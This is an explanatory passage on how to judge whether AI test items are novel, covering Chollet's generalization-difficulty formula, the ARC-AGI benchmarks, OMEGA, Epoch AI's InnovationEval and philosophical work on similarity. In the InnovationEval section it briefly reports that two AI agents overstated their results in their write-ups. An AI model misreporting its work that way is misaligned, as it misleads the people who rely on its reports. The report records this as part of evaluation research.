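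Suppose an engineer trains a program on ordinary pencil problems, expects someone to ask the reversed question, and adds a rule to add and then divide when the question gives the number left and asks for the number of boxes. The training problems included no such question. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, which is handling situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, where the situations must also be new to the developer. Answering the reversed question counts only as system-centric generalization, because the engineer had already worked out how to solve it.

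He also describes three levels of generalization:

| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Further cases of a known task | A program trained on many labelled photos of cats and dogs sorts new photos |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations within a wide family of tasks | A household robot makes coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Whole tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People learn skills that nothing in their past closely resembles |

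Like near and far transfer in psychology, these levels are too coarse to grade a single item. One unfamiliar kitchen may be almost identical to the robot's practice kitchen, and another may have no coffee machine.

### The formula for generalization difficulty

For a finer measure, Chollet compares the lengths of computer programs. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill on the test, and TrainSol the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training material. The generalization difficulty is

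GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Here H(Sol) is the length of Sol, and H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest program that produces a good enough test solution when given TrainSol as input. GD is near 0 if the training solution already works on the test and near 1 if it is no help.

A pupil's exercise book might contain hundreds of problems about boxes of pencils, each solved by multiplying and then subtracting. The shortest program that gets them all right is "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third", because a list of hundreds of answers would be longer. That program also solves the theatre question, so the question's GD is about 0. The reversed question needs the same operations undone in the opposite order, so its GD is somewhere in the middle. Little of the old program is useful for the handshake question, so its GD is closer to 1.

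But if the book contains only the original problem, the shortest program that gets it right just writes 28. That program doesn't help with the theatre question, so GD is now high. One example doesn't determine the method, even if a sensible pupil would guess it. Chang and colleagues' k-coverage also depends on how much evidence the examples provide, though it counts shared contexts instead of measuring program length.

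To take the developer into account, Chollet gives the shortest program a second input, the system as it was before training:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

Suppose Sol is 1,000 bits long and TrainSol supplies all but 400 of those bits, so GD is 0.4. If a rule the engineer wrote into the system supplies 300 of the remaining 400, the developer-aware GD is 0.1.

Nobody can calculate these values exactly. A working program sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, but proving that it is the shortest means ruling out every shorter program. However long we wait, some of those will still be running, and no general method can determine whether they will ever stop with the right answer. Estimates don't solve the problem, because overestimating both lengths can make their ratio too high or too low. Program length also depends on the programming language, which matters most when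 the solutions are short.

### Objections to the measure

Chollet uses generalization difficulty (GD) in his definition of intelligence. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it reaches high skill on tasks with high GD with few priors and little experience. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Even if that doubt is justified, GD could still be a good measure of novelty.

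*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a blog post, raises an objection more relevant to novelty, that priors are a mathematical convenience and summarise a person's beliefs badly. The developer-aware formula needs a clear boundary between what a system starts with and what it learns, and a language model has no obvious one. A puzzle with three examples may be extremely novel if the starting point is the untrained network, but hardly novel if it is the finished model, which was trained on a large part of the web.

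The formula also doesn't account for what a system learned. A pupil who memorised the answers to all the pencil problems will fail the theatre question, even though the question's GD is about 0. The low value correctly indicates that the practice was sufficient, but it doesn't predict the pupil's score.

### How the ARC-AGI tests apply the idea

Since GD can't be calculated, Chollet designed a test intended to control for what a system already knows. Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, then apply it to a new input. For example, the input grids might show green loops on a black background, and the output grids might show the same loops filled with yellow. The next task would have a different rule.

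The tasks assume only "core knowledge", which people acquire early in life. It includes knowing that objects persist and that agents have goals, being able to count small numbers of things, and understanding simple geometry. Stating these priors is meant to make comparisons between people and machines fairer.

Hidden tasks are supposed to keep the rules new to developers too. *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for participants, lists about 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. One evaluation set is public, a "semi-private" set is for testing commercial models, and a private set determines the results of the annual competition, in which programs run without internet access. The semi-private set is harder to protect because testing a commercial model requires sending the tasks to the company's servers.

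Version 2, from March 2025, kept the grids but used more complex rules, such as ones that change with context. People without special training could still solve all of its tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition.

Version 3 of ARC-AGI, from March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small turn-based games that have no instructions. An agent must find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games still need only core knowledge and that people can solve all of them. A low score on the first two versions could mean that a system failed to infer a rule from the evidence provided. A low score on version 3 could also mean that the system failed to gather the evidence.

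### Scores on the three versions

| Version | Earlier result | Result in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39%, the record in June 2024 | 98.5%, GPT-6.2 |
| 2 | 24.0%, the winner of the 2025 competition | 95.8%, GPT-6.2; 91.25%, the winner of the 2026 competition |
| 3 | 0.37%, the best of four leading models in March 2026 | 100%, GPT-6.2 with its developer's memory features; 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard software |

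The late scores for GPT-6.2 come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, and the launch scores for version 3 come from Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports this year's competition result and the score with the standard software.

The competition provides the best evidence of progress on version 2, because entrants can't see its private tasks and their programs can't send those tasks anywhere. The winning score rose by 67 points in a year. Since June, models from three companies have each reached exactly 98.5% on version 1, the highest score on the results page. The last 1.5% may therefore be ambiguous or faulty tasks rather than especially novel ones.

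Scores on version 3 depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. An alternative preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with the alternative. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%, according to Faisal.

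The games were equally new to Astra in both cases, so novelty can't explain most of the points it lost with the standard software. The same is probably true of some of the very low early scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

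### Does practice make the tasks familiar?

Developers can prepare for ARC-AGI without seeing a hidden task by generating large numbers of similar puzzles. The winners of the 2025 competition relied heavily on such puzzles and also kept training their model during the test.

ARC Prize suspects that commercial models have also had a lot of practice. ARC's data files encode each colour as a digit, with 3 for green. A summary of the foundation's analysis, *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), reports that models used the correct colours without being told the code, and cites this as evidence of overfitting, meaning the models had adapted to the benchmark itself.

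The colour code is good evidence that the models' training data included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that helped. The fact that 3 means green doesn't indicate what to do with a green loop. But a model that has learned the code was probably also trained on many solved tasks, and could have learned which kinds of rule to try first.

ARC's designers released the public training tasks to allow some practice. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that trained only on ARC puzzles, with no text, and solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks in version 1. Vakde says that each puzzle uses a different rule, but that every concept needed for the evaluation occurs somewhere in the training set. On this account, the tasks are new combinations of familiar ideas, much like the questions in CFQ. The same network scored only 7% on version 2, so this kind of practice evidently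 prepares a system less well for the later tasks.

The games in version 3 should be harder to prepare for. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Astra could hardly have remembered the rules of a hidden game unless the game had leaked. But it could have learned from the public games how to investigate hidden ones, and developers had known the format for more than five months by then.

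Chollet's definition can account for practice without banning it. Training on extra puzzles increases a system's experience and often lowers the generalization difficulty of the test, so the same score counts for less. Applying the definition to the leaderboard would require knowing how many similar puzzles each model had trained on, but the results page lists only scores. The scores of 98.5% and 95.8% show that the models can now solve these tasks, but they don't measure how much the models had to work out for themselves.

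ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version for early 2027. Faisal writes that it will test whether systems can create new ideas, not just apply known ones.

### OMEGA's three kinds of novelty

Researchers can more closely control what a model has practiced by training it themselves. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 problem templates from six areas of mathematics to build matching training and test sets. It distinguishes three kinds of generalization, adapted from the philosopher Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

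| Kind | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: a harder case of a known skill | Count the rectangles formed by sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: a new combination of skills | Find common factors of whole numbers; find the roots of polynomials | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative: a new approach | Count words by listing cases | Count words in a problem where listing cases is impractical |

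One training problem of the last kind asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Splitting into cases by the number of c's gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. The test problem asks for the number of words of length *n* when there are *n* − 1 copies each of three letters. The number of cases grows with *n*, but subtraction avoids the casework. With unlimited copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter *n* times use too many copies. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 for five letters.

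Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each training set had 1,000 problems. They compared the model's scores before and after training, both on problems like the ones it had practised and on problems with the intended kind of novelty.

The model often improved on problems harder than those it had practised. In logic puzzles, its accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the practised difficulty levels and reached 83% at higher ones. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised levels and 8 points at higher ones. On the common-factor problems with the largest answers, accuracy stayed at 3%, even when training included every level but the hardest. OMEGA grades these problems by the size of the answer, and the standard method is the same for large and small numbers, so this failure is evidence about laborious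 calculation rather than structural novelty.

Combining skills was harder. Training improved the separate skills but typically added less than 6 points on problems that combined them. Some closely related pairs of skills gained 7.5 to 15 points in follow-up experiments.

These results may understate the model's ability to combine skills, because it had not always learned the separate skills. One test combined problems about rotated polygons with problems about counting patterns in random words. After training, the model solved 69% of the polygon problems but only 16% of the pattern problems. If a combined problem required both skills, and success on one were independent of success on the other, the model would solve about 0.69 × 0.16 = 11% of the combined problems even if it had no difficulty combining the skills.

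The combined problem in that test was to count rectangles in a 12-sided polygon, which also appears in OMEGA as a harder case of the octagon problem. The two uses of the item differ only in the model's training. A model that has counted rectangles in octagons needs to extend a method, whereas a model that has practised rotations and word patterns needs to find one. Letters in a word are only loosely related to rectangles in a polygon, so this item may require more than combining the two skills.

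On problems that needed a new approach, accuracy stayed low after training, often at 0%. One group improved by 10 points, but Sun and colleagues read the solutions and found the model still using the old method, on variants simple enough for it to work. On another group, about matrix rank, accuracy was 70% before training and fell by 30 points afterwards. Practising the usual method had apparently made the model less likely to use a better one.

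The 70% also shows that "new approach" means new relative to the 1,000 training problems. The model had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and it evidently had a way to solve most of those matrix problems. Another test problem is to solve *x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* removes the middle terms and leaves *t*⁵ − 32/*t*⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in *t*⁵. Few students would think of this substitution, but mathematicians have known it for centuries and call such equations De Moivre quintics. A model that had read about them would only need to recognise that this equation is one.

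OMEGA is good evidence that brief training on one method can leave a small model unable to find another. Researchers could separate novelty from difficulty by also training the model directly on the combined and transformative problems. If it still failed, the problems would be too hard for it whether or not they were new. Sun and colleagues also tested four stronger models from early 2025, including o4-mini, and their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems became more complex. Those tests involved no special training, so they measure the effect of complexity and provide little evidence about novelty.

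### When newer models already know the answer

Epoch AI tried to pose a research problem that was new to the models but had a known solution. In its InnovationEval test, an AI agent has to invent a technique for training AI models that works as well as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The first version used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agent can succeed with this method or any other that has the same benefit.

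The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. According to Owen's full report (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 40% to 60%, the models would have raised it to 43% and 40.4%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so the task was closer to carrying out a published idea than to inventing one. Neither fully solved it, which suggests that finding the idea was not the only obstacle. Prior knowledge may not explain all of the improvement, because the newer models may also have been better at research.

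Nobody had changed the task between the two sets of tests. It lost its novelty because the newer models had learned about the solution.

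## Why structural novelty depends on the level of description

Whether an item is judged novel can also depend on the level of description chosen, even when the item and the reference set stay the same. The two questions about Ana's pencils are an example. In the original, she has 3 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 8 and has 28 left. The reversed question gives the 28 and asks for the number of boxes.

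### One pair, several verdicts

As text, the two questions differ by only a few words. As arithmetic, they are opposites, because the original requires multiplying and subtracting and the reversed one requires adding and dividing. As algebra, they are the same, because both use the equation *ab* − *c* = *d*, where Ana has *a* boxes of *b* pencils, gives away *c* and has *d* left. The unknown is *d* in the original question and *a* in the reversed one. A pupil who has learned to turn a story into an equation and solve it can solve both questions, and thousands of other textbook problems, the same way.

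| Level of description | Original | Reversed | Is the reversed question new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the wording | Ana gives away pencils from boxes of 12 | The same | No |
| Calculation with its numbers | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 8 = 28 | 28 + 8 = 36, 36 / 12 = 3 | Yes |
| Operations | Multiply, then subtract | Add, then divide | Yes |
| Equation | *ab* − *c* = *d* | *ab* − *c* = *d* | No |
| Strategy | Translate into algebra and solve | The same | No |

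The wording row describes the question, and the other four rows describe the solution. From the calculation down to the strategy, each row leaves out some detail from the row above. Omitting detail can make different solutions look the same, but solutions that already match will still match, so an item that is new at one of these levels is also new at every more detailed level of the solution. The theatre question is new only as a calculation with particular numbers, the reversed question is also new as a sequence of operations, and the handshake question is new even as an equation. An evaluator who reports the coarsest level at which an item is still new tells readers much more than one who only calls it "novel".

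Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, have names for the two kinds of pencil question. They call a problem "result-unknown" if the missing number comes at the end of the story and "start-unknown" if it comes at the beginning. In one of their pairs, a waiter called Ted takes the $81.90 he earned, subtracts $66 in tips and divides by 6 hours to find his hourly wage. In the other version, Ted multiplies his wage by 6, adds the $66 and gets $81.90. A student can solve the second version by working backwards, which leads to the same calculation as the first, (81.90 − 66) / 6 = 2.65, even though the story runs in the opposite direction. Ana's stories run in the same direction but lead to opposite calculations.

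### Goodman's argument against similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar means little unless we specify in what respect. If sharing one property were enough, everything would be similar to everything else, and if sharing every property were required, no two things would be similar.

Counting shared properties doesn't help either. Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it, so among *n* things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² classes. The first table in this report had four items, so any two of them share 2² = 4 of the 15 non-empty classes. By this count, the original pencil question has as much in common with the handshake question as with its own reversal.

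Counting shared properties is unhelpful because it gives arbitrary groupings the same weight as meaningful ones. One could count only the important properties, but which ones matter depends on who is comparing and why. Goodman's example is luggage at an airport, where a pilot cares about weight and a passenger cares about the owner and destination. He also says that once someone has specified the shared property, the word "similar" adds nothing. For test items, one could replace "these two have the same structure" with "both fit the equation *ab* − *c* = *d*", which is more informative and easier to check.

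Goodman made the same point about scientific experiments. Two trials always differ in some way, and we need a theory to decide whether the second repeats the first.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, agree that similarity is flexible but deny that it is arbitrary. They argue that the act of comparing two things predictably determines which respects count. They cite an experiment in which Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. People grouped the countries by political system when communist Poland was on the list, and by geography when Norway was. Judgments about test items may shift in the same way. The two pencil questions may look like a pair when the handshake question is beside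 them, but the reversed one may look like the odd one out when the theatre question is there instead.

Medin and colleagues also object that Goodman's account treats properties as a list of separate items. They suspect that someone who hears that quaggas are similar to zebras will be fairly confident that quaggas have hooves but less sure about stripes, because hooves go with many other features of a zebra. They had no data on this example, but it fits Gentner's theory that people prefer to match whole systems of relations. On that theory, the equation is a better match between the pencil questions than the number 12, because the equation connects all the quantities.

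This is a good reply to the objection that similarity is too vague for psychologists to study. It is less useful to an evaluator, who needs to know which comparison to make. People's answers about Austria shifted in an orderly way, but neither Sweden nor Hungary is the correct answer.

### The reference class problem and the two extremes

Statisticians have a similar difficulty when they estimate the probability of a single event. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of an insurer estimating how likely a customer, Alice, is to die within a year. The insurer has to use the death rate in a group of similar people, called a reference class. Nobody matches Alice in every detail, so the insurer must ignore some details when choosing the group. Grouping people by age gives one rate and grouping them by medical condition gives another, and the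 data don't determine which rate is Alice's.

A teacher predicting whether a pupil will solve the reversed question has the same problem. Suppose the pupil has solved 90% of questions about pencils, 75% of questions that fit *ab* − *c* = *d*, and 40% of questions that require adding and then dividing. All three rates are accurate, and the reversed question belongs to all three groups.

A level of description is useful for a particular test only if some of the items are new at that level and others are not. At the most detailed level, even a question repeated word for word is new, because the pupil sees it on a different day, so every right answer is evidence of generalisation. *The Specific Evidence Rule*, a paper on statistical evidence about individuals, objects to reference classes with a single member for the related reason that such a class is no longer general. At the coarsest level,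 every solution can be described as "read the question and work out the answer", so no item is ever new and no right answer can be evidence of generalisation.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose one evaluator groups questions by equation and predicts that pupils will solve 75% of reversed questions, while another groups them by operations and predicts 40%. One pupil's answer to one question is weak evidence for either prediction. But if a thousand pupils try such questions and 42% succeed, the first prediction is clearly wrong, and the evaluator can correct it. In general, the cases on which two prediction methods disagree form a new reference class, which evaluators can use to improve at least one of the methods. Two methods therefore can't remain equally well supported while disagreeing widely about a large share of cases, though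 the choice of class for a single item remains open.

### What existing definitions would conclude

Researchers' definitions use different levels of description. The table applies five of these definitions to the reversed pencil question, with the original question as the only item in the reference set.

| Definition | Is the reversed question new? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of four words | No | Both contain "boxes of 12 pencils" |
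| Zhao and colleagues' solution template | Yes | (d₃ + d₂) / d₁ is not d₁ × d₂ − d₃ |
| Dziri and colleagues' full computation | Yes, from the first step | The original never adds 28 and 8 |
| Chang and colleagues' k-coverage | Yes | One example can't show that any fragments are interchangeable |
| Spiesberger and colleagues' semantic duplicate | It depends on the pupil | A pupil who can solve the original could try 1, 2 and then 3 boxes |

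The level at which novelty is defined can change a test's result. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 items. All 100 have new wording, 40 need a new sequence of operations, and 5 need a new equation. If the model solves 16 of the 40 and 1 of the 5, its success rate on new items is 70% when novelty is defined by wording, 40% by sequence of operations, and 20% by equation. The lower rates could reflect difficulty rather than novelty, since items with unusual structures may also be harder.

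### Picking a level to suit the conclusion

A coarse description helps critics of AI systems because it lets them call an item's method familiar. They can then give a model little credit for solving the item, or say that it couldn't solve even a familiar problem. Defenders benefit from a fine description, under which the same item counts as new. They can treat a success as solving something new and excuse a failure because the model had never met such a problem. Using one level consistently doesn't prevent this bias, since each side can still interpret every result in its own favour. It helps to choose the level before seeing the answers and to check whether the main conclusion holds at the next level up or down.

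The 120 problems in FormulaOne can be described as structurally alike, because a single theorem guarantees a method for all of them, or as structurally different, because the solver must work out what to record for each one. A critic could say that the models had the method and still failed, and a defender could say that they faced 120 different puzzles. ISOSCI's structure types are coarse enough to group a gas calculation with an acidity calculation, so a model that improves on only one of them looks inconsistent.

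General claims about AI can be equally ambiguous. In February 2026, a mathematician quoted in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* said AI was not so good at problems "far outside the kinds of problems that already have been solved". AI has since settled famous open problems. Whether those results refute the claim depends partly on how broad a "kind" is.

### The elliptic-curve records of 2026

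A 2026 record involving elliptic curves is new at some levels of description and almost twenty years old at another. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinite families of solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether the rank has an upper limit.

In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column described the search for curves of higher rank. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* (Bischoff, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude needed only days to beat the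 record. Searchers have since found three curves of rank at least 32. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist who worked on two of them with Elkies and Klagsbrun, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves.

All the new curves come from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a suitable surface into curves of high rank.

| Level of description | Was it new in 2026? |
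|---|---|
| The equation of the curve | Yes |
| A rank of at least 30 | Yes |
| The surface | Partly: Li found several useful new ones, starting in August |
| Slicing a surface to find curves of high rank | No, it dates from 2006 |

A defender of AI can accurately say that Claude helped find objects mathematicians had sought for years, and a critic can accurately say that the method already existed. The mathematician Andrej Dujella includes both levels of description in his assessment. He calls AI a real participant in the search but notes that a human had constructed the geometric object behind the records.

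Settling whether ranks have a limit probably requires novelty at a coarser level. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks it would take a genuinely new idea. Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes half-expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested that someone had an unpublished method for reaching any rank. The records stopped at 32, and Combes sees no hint that anyone, human or machine, has such a method.

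### Ways to fix the level

An evaluator can choose the level of description based on the purpose of the test. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can undo a calculation should treat the reversed question as new, but an algebra teacher checking whether pupils can set up equations can treat both questions as the same. This approach gives a reason for the choice, takes no extra work, and lets the evaluator state the level in advance. But tests with different purposes will use different levels, so their results on "novel" items aren't comparable. Some purposes, such as measuring reasoning in general, are also too vague to determine a level.

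Experts can recognise a shared method behind different stories, as the physicists in Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's study did. Their agreement makes the choice of level of description less dependent on one evaluator's preference. However, experts can agree because they learned from the same books. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, asked teachers and researchers to rank problems by how hard students would find them. The rankings closely matched the order implicit in textbooks but differed systematically from how students performed. Most of the 67 high school teachers and most of the 35 researchers expected story problems to be harder than matching equations, whereas Koedinger and Nathan found that beginning algebra students did better on the story problems. These judgments were about difficulty rather than structure,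 but they show that experts can share a mistaken view of what a problem demands of a beginner.

**Whether learning one item helps with the other.** This replaces opinion with an experiment. In a simple version, an evaluator predicts a pupil's chance *p* of a right answer from

log(p / (1 − p)) = s + e + g × T

where *s* is the pupil's ability, *e* is how easy the skill is, *T* is how often the pupil has practised it, and *g* is the benefit of each practice. If both pencil questions use one skill, practice on the original should raise *T* for the reversed question. If they use two, it shouldn't. The evaluator can fit both versions and see which better predicts answers that were not used in the fitting.

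*Testing Theories of Transfer Using Error Rate Learning Curves* (Koedinger, Yudelson and Pavlik, 2016) makes this type of comparison with eight datasets from educational software. Models in which practice improves specific components of a skill gave better predictions than models in which it improves a broad mental faculty. This is evidence against very coarse levels of description, at least for students, but it doesn't show whether operations or equations are the better level.

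Learning can also fail to carry over between items that look the same. In *Does test-enhanced learning transfer for triple associates?* (2015), participants practised recalling the third word of a triplet from the other two. This practice helped little or not at all when they later had to recall a different word from the same triplet. The pencil questions also ask for different members of one set, but a pupil can work out a missing number from the others, which isn't possible with unrelated words.

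Another problem is that sorting items by whether practising one helps with another may not produce clear groups. Goodman describes three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is on all three. Similarly, each pair among three test items could share a different step, so that practising any one helps with the others although no single method solves them all. How much practice helps also depends on what the learner already knows. Wen and colleagues' olympiad pairs raised models' scores only slightly, perhaps because the models already knew the techniques.

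**What the examinee represents.** The most direct approach is to find out how an examinee solves the item. Koedinger and Nathan describe students who solve start-unknown problems by algebra, by working backwards, or by guessing and testing. On the reversed pencil question, a pupil who guesses 2 boxes calculates 2 × 12 − 8 = 16, sees that this is too low, and tries 3. That pupil repeats the original method a few times, while a pupil who works backwards has to add and divide instead.

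Describing an item by the method the examinee uses comes closest to what "new to the examinee" should mean, but the same item can then be new to one examinee and familiar to another, which makes scores hard to compare. It also requires good evidence of how the examinee reached the answer. A pupil's working may provide it. A language model's written steps are less reliable evidence, because GPT-3 often multiplied correctly after making errors in its steps. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, but so far they can interpret only part of it. Inferring the method from right and wrong answers alone would be circular if the evaluator then used the method to explain those same answers.
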